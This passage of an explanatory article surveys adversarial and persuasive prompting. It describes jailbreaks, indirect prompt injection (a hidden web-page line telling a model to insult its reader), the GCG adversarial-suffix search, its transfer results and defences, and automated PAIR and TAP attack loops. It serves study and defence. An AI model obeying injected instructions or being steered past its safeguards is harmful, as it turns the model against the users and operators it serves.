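# Persuasive and adversarial prompting: how inputs steer the outputs and decisions of language models

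## What does it mean to steer a language model through its prompt?

Adversarial and persuasive prompting are ways of getting a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give an answer or make a decision that its developers trained it to avoid. Both change only the prompt, the text that goes into the model. People find adversarial prompts through trial and error, automated search or mathematical optimisation, and some look like gibberish. Persuasive prompts use arguments, flattery, appeals to authority and other pressures that would also make sense to a human listener. Users have shared such prompts on social media since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the prompts can now do more harm because companies connect models to email, databases and software tools.

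Suppose a user types a harmless request to a chatbot, "call me a jerk." Its developers trained it not to be rude, so it politely declines. Because of how language models produce text, the same chatbot may comply if the user adds a compliment or, in some cases, a string of odd characters.

### Tokens, context and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the set of tokens the model can take into account at once. It holds the developer's or operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents or web pages the application has fetched, and any part of the reply already generated. The model uses all of this to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted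 random draw, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again.

Write *x* for the context and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

P(reply | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, enter into every one of these factors, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The user can change only *x*. But *x* stands in every factor too, so a different prompt can produce an entirely different reply from the same weights. Take some invented numbers. After the bare request for an insult, 70% of the probability might go to replies that decline and 30% to replies that comply. After an added sentence about rehearsing a comedy sketch, the split might be 20% and 80%. Nothing in the model has changed, and a fresh conversation without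 the sentence goes back to 70 and 30. (Where an application has a memory feature, it typically stores notes and puts them back into the context, which is again a change to *x*.)

The product also shows why the first few words of a reply matter so much. Everything after *y*₁ is conditioned on it, so a reply that opens with "Sure" tends to go on to comply. Because the reply is a random draw, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an insult on the next, and researchers have to measure how often each occurs.

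A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, its context window. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. NIST compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over other text, but this training creates only a tendency.

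### Where refusals come from

Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of internet text, which includes plenty of insults. Instruction tuning then adjusts the weights on a much smaller set of ideal assistant replies. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards replies that the second model scores highly. The model learns both helpfulness and refusal in these later stages, because the examples and comparisons favour clear answers to some requests and polite refusals of others. It can still write an insult, since later training only makes insults less likely after certain prompts. Developers also have to avoid training the model to refuse too much. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of model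 safeguards, pairs every harmful prompt with a benign counterpart because a model that refuses both is overcautious and less useful.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) first explained how these aims come into conflict. Developers train one model for language modelling, instruction following and safety, and a prompt can force a choice between them. They called this competing objectives. In their simplest example, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply begins with that phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation in the sort of text the model saw in pretraining, so the model goes on to write the insult the user asked for.

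Wei and colleagues tested this by changing details of the prompts. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the forbidden content. A second family of prompts banned the words and phrases that refusals normally contain. When the researchers reversed these rules, so that the prompt invited apologies, the attack failed on every request in the set. This is decent evidence that the content of the instructions made the attacks succeed, rather than the length or oddity of the prompts. But the experiments examined only the models' behaviour, not their internal workings, so the idea that one objective outweighs another remains an inference.

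Their other failure mode, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse it. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training had probably included few or no such requests. A user who wants an insult could try the same with a cipher or an uncommon language.

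Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests, and on over 96% of all the requests tried. The targets included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now very old models. Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would not fix the problem and that safety mechanisms would have to become as sophisticated as the models they guard. A test from July 2026 fits that prediction reasonably well. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran one set of attacks against four leading models, and its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports hundreds of widely reusable jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic protects Fable 5 with safety classifiers as well as safety training. The classifiers are separate systems that screen inputs or outputs and block some of them,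 so the lack of such jailbreaks does not show that the conflict inside the model is gone.

Researchers still use the 2023 account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and stating that the specific reasons why safeguards fail remain poorly understood. Later summaries tend to reduce competing objectives to a conflict between helpfulness and safety. In the original account, the pretraining objective also pushes the model to comply, and without that it is hard to explain why the trick with the opening phrase works.

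### Where instruction ends and attack begins

Every prompt steers a language model by changing the probabilities of its possible replies. Ordinary instructions such as "Answer in French" do this as well as attacks, so the usual criterion for an attack is intention. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone builds or searches for to make a model behave against the intentions of its developer or operator (whoever runs the application). A persuasive prompt seeks the same change through reasons, emotion or social cues that would also make sense to a person.

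The two categories overlap. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model, treats persuasion as one of seven families of adversarial technique, and a flattering plea meant to break a rule fits both definitions. "Persuasive" describes how a prompt steers a model, without requiring anything of the model itself. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a social-science definition in which persuasion needs a recipient with free will. It is very unclear whether a language model has anything of the kind, and much easier to judge whether a text would make sense to a person.

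An adversarial suffix is easy to distinguish from persuasion. It is a string of word fragments and punctuation that a user adds after a request, such as the request for an insult. A program chooses the string, using the model's own gradients to make compliance more likely. A person would find no reason in it to do anything. The two methods also differ in perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. In a comparison by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, prompts with optimised suffixes had a perplexity of about 15,900, while persuasive rewrites had one of about 24.

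A false claim of authority is harder to classify. The user might say that a famous AI researcher has promised the model's help, a tactic that GeekWire, a technology news site, reports was highly effective in a 2025 experiment. People fall for name-dropping too, so this is a persuasive prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues put claims about the model's own state, such as an announcement that it is running in administrator mode, into a separate family called privilege escalation. The boundary is thin, because a person could also act on a bare claim of rank, as many employees have done by giving a password to a caller who claimed to be from IT. Text that copies the layout of a system message probably works because it resembles something in the training data, and is closer to the meaningless string.

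The claim is illegitimate because it is false and comes from the wrong source. An operator who runs a comedy application can permit insults by saying so in the system prompt. A user who writes the same sentence has no such authority, but the model receives both as tokens in one context window and usually cannot check either.

A user may also answer the refusal with a sound argument. Suppose the user says that the rule against insults protects people from abuse they did not ask for, whereas this user is an adult who asked to be insulted as practice for a stage role that requires keeping a straight face. If all of this is true, the reason for refusing no longer applies, and most developers would presumably want the model to comply. The argument is then ordinary use, although a liar could send the same words. But if the application is a children's homework helper and its operator forbids insults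 in all circumstances, the same honest argument goes against the operator's intention and counts as a persuasive prompt.

So the answer depends on whether the claims are true and whether the developer or operator would want the model to consider them, as well as on the wording. This makes it harder to treat resistance to persuasion as a virtue in itself, because a model that no argument could persuade would persist in its mistakes when users corrected them.

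### Who supplies the text, and what they want

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model: who the attacker is, what access they have and what they are after. The most obvious attacker is the user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to refuse, though usage varies slightly. Wei and colleagues use "jailbreak attack" for any attempt, successful or not, while Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and stresses that some allow only minor misbehaviour.

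The text can also come from another model. NIST describes automated set-ups in which an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge scores the answers, without a person having to refine the next attempt. An attacker model could try hundreds of ways of asking for the same insult.

The text that steers a model can also come from a third party. In prompt injection, someone other than the user or operator places instructions in material that the model will process, and the user is often the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, but the page's author has hidden a line in it telling any model to call its reader a jerk, and the summary includes the insult. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because its broader definition of prompt injection also covers users who try to override the system prompt.

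Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output probabilities. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's replies. Some services offer intermediate access by also returning token probabilities or letting users adjust the random sampling of tokens. An attacker without a closed model's weights may build a prompt on an open model and hope for transfer, meaning that the prompt also works on a model it wasn't built on. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, but this is no longer prompting because it changes the model itself. An attack is called static if it is fixed in advance and adaptive if it changes in response to the target's replies.

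The most familiar aim is compliance, where the attacker gets the model to write the insult. An attacker may instead want to change a stated belief, which is the answer a model gives when asked whether a claim is true, for instance whether insulting a willing adult does any harm. The belief is only "stated" because the answer doesn't establish what, if anything, the model believes internally. The third aim is to change a decision. For example, a model that moderates a forum might let an insulting post through because the post contains a clever plea to its moderator. That model has acted against its operator's wishes, even though nobody asked it for forbidden content and it may never produce a rude word.

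### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, that a stated judge counts as successful attacks:

ASR = successes ÷ attempts (or requests)

An attack's success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per request. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues rewrite each request in seven ways and count the request as a success if any version works. If each version had an independent 10% chance of working (an invented figure), the success rate would be 10% per attempt and about 52% per request.

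A compliance rate also needs a baseline. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2025 experiment, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a model complied about 28% of the time when asked plainly to call the user a jerk, and nearly 50% when the request came with flattery. Reporting only the second number would credit flattery with compliance that would have happened without it. Across all the requests in that study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, from 33.3% to 72.0%.

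Studies also need a way to decide what counts as a success. Early studies often searched replies for stock phrases of refusal and counted replies without them as successes. Many now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, often against written criteria. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. If the chatbot responds to "call me a jerk" with the history of the word "jerk", it has neither refused nor insulted anyone, but a check that looked only for apologies would count the reply as a successful attack.

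## How do optimised adversarial suffixes work?

A program builds an adversarial suffix by guided trial and error. It puts a row of filler tokens after the request. Then it swaps one token for another, checks whether the model has become more likely to comply, and repeats the swap and check hundreds of times. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that most research on suffixes uses or extends. GCG needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients. Attackers without that access have to transfer a suffix from an open model or use a black-box search.

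### What the search aims for

Suppose the request is "call me a jerk". The program leaves it as it is and adds a suffix *s*, typically of 20 tokens. To compare one suffix with another, it needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to complying. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply begins with an agreeable phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is an insult". If *t*₁, … *t*ₘ are the tokens of this opening and *x* is the rest of the context, the loss is:

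L(*s*) = −log P(*t*₁ … *t*ₘ | *x*, *s*) = −[log P(*t*₁ | *x*, *s*) + … + log P(*t*ₘ | *x*, *s*, *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)]

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open this way, and the loss grows as the opening becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, an opening with a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.00.

Repeating the request in the opening keeps the model on the subject. If the program aimed only for the word "Sure", the search might settle on an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, which also makes "Sure" a likely first word. The program doesn't aim for a complete reply, word for word, because many different insults would do, and a target that fits one request is useless for a suffix that should work on many.

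All this relies on the effect that Wei and colleagues described as competing objectives, in which a model is unlikely to refuse once its reply has begun by agreeing. The loss measures only the opening of the reply, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model will go on to write an insult. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports some failed attacks in which the model offered to help and then refused.

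In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens during the search and found that most of the difficulty lay in getting the first token of the opening. This makes sense, since that token largely determines whether the model complies or refuses. They then split the search in two, first looking for a suffix that produces "Sure" and then using it as the starting point for the full opening. Against Llama-2-Chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, this raised the success rate on new requests from 19.5% to 39.0% with the same number of search steps.

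### Why the program has to test its guesses

An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. A program optimising a text suffix has to replace whole tokens, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "table". With 20 positions and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps, and testing each one means running the model once. Testing them all before each change would take far too long.

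GCG uses the gradient to narrow down which token swaps to test. A language model first represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The program can calculate how the loss would change if these entries moved slightly, even though the resulting vectors would not correspond to any text. One such calculation gives a rough score to every possible replacement at every position. In the standard settings, the program keeps the 256 best-scoring tokens for each of the 20 positions, which leaves 5,120 swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this process from the new suffix, usually for 500 steps.

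The program has to run the model on the candidates because the gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change, and a swap is a large one. In an example with invented numbers, the current suffix gives the opening "Sure, here is an insult" a probability of 0.05, and the program has used the gradient to shortlist three replacements.

| Suffix | Probability of the opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|
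| Current | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| With replacement A | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| With replacement B | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| With replacement C | 0.03 | 3.51 |

The gradient favoured all three replacements, but C makes the insult less likely. The program keeps B, and the next step begins with a loss of 1.61. GCG is greedy because it always takes the best available swap without looking ahead, so it can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves much.

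Testing 512 candidates at each of 500 steps takes 256,000 runs of the model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give a total of 513,000 runs for a suffix built on two models. They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method from 2020, also combines gradients with token swaps, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. In a test where the model had to output an exact string, this difference raised Zou and colleagues' success rate against Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, from 25% of strings with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG. Against Llama-2-Chat, the rate rose from 3% to 57%.

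The suffixes look like gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also attributes this to updating tokens separately, as earlier attacks on text classifiers did. The search keeps a swap that lowers the loss even if the new token doesn't fit with the tokens on either side.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works on only one request is of limited use to an attacker who must pay for a quarter of a million runs to get it. To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for several requests:

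L_total(*s*) = L₁(*s*) + L₂(*s*) + … + Lₖ(*s*)

Each loss has its own target opening, but all share one suffix. The program also adds up the gradients when it makes the shortlist.

In another invented example, the user also wants a rude limerick about himself. One candidate suffix has a loss of 1.6 on the insult and 3.5 on the limerick, a total of 5.1. Another has a loss of 2.2 on each, a total of 4.4, so the program keeps it even though the first suffix is better at getting the insult. The rejected suffix gives the two openings probabilities of about 20% and 3%, and the winner gives each about 11%, so the averages are almost equal. The totals differ because the loss is logarithmic, which penalises a near-certain failure heavily. The sum therefore favours suffixes that are adequate on every request over those that do very well on only one.

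Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with a single request and added another only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They also limited the size of each request's gradient before adding it to the others, which presumably stops one difficult request from dominating the search. The sum can also include gradients from several models, in the hope that a suffix that works on all of them exploits something other models share. This requires the models to share a vocabulary, because each entry in a gradient corresponds to a particular token.

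A suffix optimised against a single request can also work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues built 1,200 such suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

### What the 2023 attacks achieved

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on all 25 original requests and 98% of the new ones. Against Llama-2-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones. Optimising a separate suffix for each request succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama-2-Chat, so looking for a universal suffix may have kept the search from getting stuck.

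The transfer results got the most attention, because they involved commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They built suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another small open model, and tried them on 388 requests. These were the success rates:

| Target model | Request alone | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
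| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several attempts at each request, using three suffixes and a longer one made by joining them. Google's PaLM 2 also got eight tries at each reply, and one harmful reply counted as a success. Elsewhere, the same study reports slightly higher rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 87.9% and 53.6%. Even the single-suffix figures were remarkable at the time, because earlier automated searches had struggled to break aligned chat models.

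Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have transferred better to OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that as the search continued, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly, but transfer to the commercial models peaked partway through and then declined as the suffix became too closely fitted to the open models.

All of these target models are obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest. They showed that a suffix built on a freely available model could sometimes work against a commercial one.

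### Why transfer is unreliable

The success rate of a transferred suffix means little unless we know how often the target model complies without one. Jain and colleagues tested suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco against Falcon, another small open model, and recorded a 70% success rate, but Falcon complied with 78% of the same requests when they had no suffix. On two other open models, ChatGLM and MPT, the suffixes succeeded only 4% and 12% of the time.

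Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, measured how much suffixes raised the attack success rate above the rate without a suffix. They rebuilt three set-ups from a 2023 study, optimised three suffixes for each, and tested them on 13 open models. They judged the replies with a separate classifier instead of the string matching used in the 2023 study. Some suffixes worked on MPT and Guanaco, but the average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama-2-Chat and Starling. A suffix optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat did not transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

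In the title, "universal" means working across models. The findings on whether suffixes work across requests were much less reassuring. Many of the open models had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies, without any preference training. These models refused plenty of harmful requests when no suffix was added, but suffixes easily got them to comply, and most of the suffixes also worked on new requests from five different areas. Models with preference training resisted much better. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on the larger Llama-2-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

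Preference training does not guarantee protection, however. Liu and colleagues report that standard GCG succeeded on 81.2% of test requests against a version of Starling, which has had such training, compared with 19.5% for Llama-2-Chat. Part of the gap between the studies may come from their different requests and judges, and Liu and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Zou and colleagues reported a much higher rate of 84% for Llama-2-Chat in 2023, so the choice of requests and judge can greatly change the measured success rate.

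Meade and colleagues reproduced the original experiment's transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They stressed that suffixes which transfer to well-trained models may exist even if GCG doesn't find them reliably. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and calls transfer "poor and inconsistent", which seems the fairest summary for models of that generation. A suffix that works on one model may also work on several others, but an attacker can't count on it.

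### What a suffix does inside the model

Why should 20 meaningless tokens undo expensive safety training? Researchers have offered three explanations, each based on a different kind of intervention.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, and forced each reply to start with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2 normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", because pretraining alone had taught it how such a sentence continues. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

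To test whether safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base versions, token by token, over a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They then started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer (prefilling). As they prefilled more tokens, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Training does little to teach models to recover from a harmful opening, because people don't naturally write example replies that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse, and a model that always refuses from the first word is rarely penalised for what it would have written later.

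On this explanation, GCG works because its loss targets the tokens where safety training is concentrated. If the suffix gets the model to start its reply with "Sure", little is left to stop it. Safety training that also covers later tokens should then make such attacks harder, and there is some evidence that it does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training schedule that makes harmful tokens less likely throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly on average as standard preference training did, and the models also resisted prefilling better. But a new training schedule may change a model in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a direct intervention would provide.

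Other researchers look for refusal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Ben-Tov and colleagues summarise this work, which includes Arditi and colleagues (2024). Researchers compare the activations for harmful and harmless requests, mostly at the last token before the reply, and extract a direction, or pattern of changes across many of these numbers, that separates the two. Jailbreaks move the activations away from this direction, and researchers can steer the model by editing its activations along it without changing the prompt. If the direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model produce the insult without any suffix, and adding it should make the model refuse a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. This work links successful attacks to a change inside the model, but it does not explain how a string of odd tokens causes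 that change.

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for that missing step in attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the user's message, a chat application inserts a few template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers took 1,000 successful GCG attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to these template tokens, and the attacks almost always failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally.

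They also tried the reverse in 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, copying what attention had delivered to the template tokens in a successful attack into a failed one. The failed attack then succeeded in most cases, even though its own suffix was still in the prompt. So the route from the suffix to the template tokens is necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

In a normal prompt, the request contributes a good deal to the final template token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. With a successful GCG suffix, the request's contribution almost disappeared in the later layers and the suffix's dominated, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. The suffix contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. Suffixes that worked on more requests also hijacked more strongly. This is only a correlation,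 but the researchers also tested what happened when they increased or reduced hijacking. Rewarding it during the search made suffixes up to five times more universal, and suppressing it in the model at least halved the attack's success.

The three explanations fit together fairly well because they describe different stages of the same process. The suffix takes over the template tokens, so less information about the harmful request reaches them. The activations there move away from the direction associated with harm, and "Sure" becomes a likely first word. Safety training has changed the later tokens much less, so the reply continues from there. Ben-Tov and colleagues present hijacking as a more direct view of the shift in activations, and note that its location agrees with Qi and colleagues' findings.

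When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled an agreeable opening and then blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, most suffixes lost more than 60% of their successful attacks. Adding GCG suffixes also made ordinary prefilling more effective. If suffixes only produced the opening, they would have had no effect in either case, because the experimenters had already written it. The suffixes must therefore keep weakening refusal after "Sure", which means that some safety behaviour survives beyond the first few tokens.

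*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a possible reason. When researchers inserted template tokens partway through a reply, the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the activations at the reply's own tokens, and the separation became clearer as the reply got longer. A model may therefore have a strong internal signal that a reply is harmful while it continues to write it, even if safety training has only a shallow effect on its output.

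These experiments require access to weights and activations, so researchers have run them on open models, most of them small. Ben-Tov and colleagues did their main analysis on a model with 2 billion parameters and checked the critical results on two others, the larger with 8 billion. The same mechanism may well operate in the largest commercial models, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights and activations of those models to check.

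### Filtering and paraphrasing

Optimised suffixes look nothing like ordinary text and depend on exact tokens. Jain and colleagues tested two simple defences, one exploiting each weakness.

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)]

The filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. A windowed version checks the text in chunks, of ten tokens in the main tests, so that a long, sensible request can't hide a short burst of gibberish. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request in their collection when it had no suffix. Across five models, both filters caught all the GCG prompts, except that the plain filter missed 1% on one model. The plain filter also blocked 6% of harmless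 prompts and the windowed one blocked 9%, which is far too many for a service with millions of users. Jain and colleagues suggest using the filter to flag prompts for further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can change the search to evade it. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the loss, so that GCG had to find suffixes that were both effective and fairly natural. GCG was evidently poor at optimising for both at once. With a modest weight on perplexity, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and they worked hardly better than no suffix. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat, and these succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the ten-token window 32% of the time.

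Fluent attacks avoid this difficulty by starting from readable language. In the comparison by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, persuasive rewrites had far lower perplexity than optimised suffixes. A filter strict enough to block the rewrites would also block much ordinary writing. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a request is harmful, and the threshold in this experiment was deliberately set to let plainly worded harmful requests through. The filter therefore works well against high-perplexity suffixes but is close to useless against attacks that read like normal prose.

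The other defence has a second language model paraphrase the prompt before the main model sees it. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of the request but not the exact tokens of the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to that model's 31% without a suffix. Paraphrasing did almost nothing for Alpaca, because that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

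Rewriting every prompt also lowered performance on ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it. An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used an open model as the paraphraser and optimised a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This required the paraphraser's weights, which an attacker would not normally have. Paraphrasing would presumably do less against a persuasive prompt, because a flattering plea or a false claim of authority survives rewording.

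### Better search methods

Jain and colleagues cautioned that their simple filters held up mainly because the search methods of 2023 were weak, and they left open whether anyone would build much better ones. Researchers have since published dozens of variations on GCG, and have recently started using AI agents to invent new ones.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 existing attack methods and asked them to write better ones. The agents wrote, tested and revised search algorithms, which then produced the suffixes. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model judged a harmful request to be safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen during development, its best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for I-GCG,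 a GCG descendant and the best earlier method. TAO-Attack, another GCG descendant, reached 30%. A second, independent run produced a quite different algorithm that succeeded 75% of the time, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

The older methods achieved a lower loss than the new ones on the single request that the agent used for development, but they did worse on the other 40. An optimiser that does very well on one example can therefore be a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is.

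The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The suffix had to make the model output the word "Hacked" when its user had asked for something else. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test prompts. The strongest older method succeeded on 82%, even after a conventional program had tuned its settings. The agents had developed their methods on three smaller, unrelated models, where the suffixes had to produce random strings of tokens. The search algorithms carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but they still optimised each suffix with full access to its weights, so the result does not show that suffixes themselves now transfer better.

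Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas, and Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Their earlier conference abstract reported success rates on the OpenAI model of up to 40% for the new methods and at most 10% for the old ones, and both figures rose sharply in the later version. In both versions the new methods succeeded far more often than the old ones, which suggests that tests with off-the-shelf GCG had made some models look safer than they were. All of these methods need gradients from the target model, so attackers can use them directly only on models whose weights they can obtain.

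## How do attackers search for adversarial prompts in ordinary language?

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still send the model a prompt, read the reply and try again. Users of ChatGPT began doing this by hand, and since 2023 researchers have automated the process with a second language model. This attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a scorer, usually an LLM judge, grades the reply. The reply and grade then go into the attacker model's context, and it writes another prompt.

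A search in ordinary language gets less feedback than GCG, which can use token probabilities to compare how close failed suffixes came to success. The attacker model has only the text of the reply, and two refusals can look much the same. But a refusal often includes a reason. If the chatbot declines to call a user a jerk because it doesn't want to hurt his feelings, the next prompt can say that he won't be hurt.

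### From a single line of revisions to a tree

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a simple form of this loop called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). In an invented example, the attacker model's first prompt requests the insult as a line in a comedy sketch. The target gives a gentle joke instead, and the judge marks this as a failure. The attacker model writes a short note on how to improve the prompt, then writes a new one about an actor who needs to practise keeping a straight face. The attacker model receives the whole history of attempts, but the target receives only the latest prompt, so nothing in its context shows that it has already refused.

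The loop ends when the judge detects a success or the rounds run out. Chao and colleagues found that many short searches worked better than a few long ones. For each request, they ran 30 searches of up to three rounds, or at most 90 prompts. On a set of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with the small open model Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% with Llama-2-Chat, 3% with an early Claude model and none with Claude 2.1. Successful searches took between 10 and 56 prompts on average, depending on the target, while GCG needed about 256,000 runs of the model.

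These rates depend heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but it counted 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, which made this mistake in only 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR's true success rates may therefore have been much higher than reported.

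PAIR revises one prompt at a time, so a search that begins with a poor idea tends to spend its remaining rounds on variations of it. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, let the search branch. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt it has kept.
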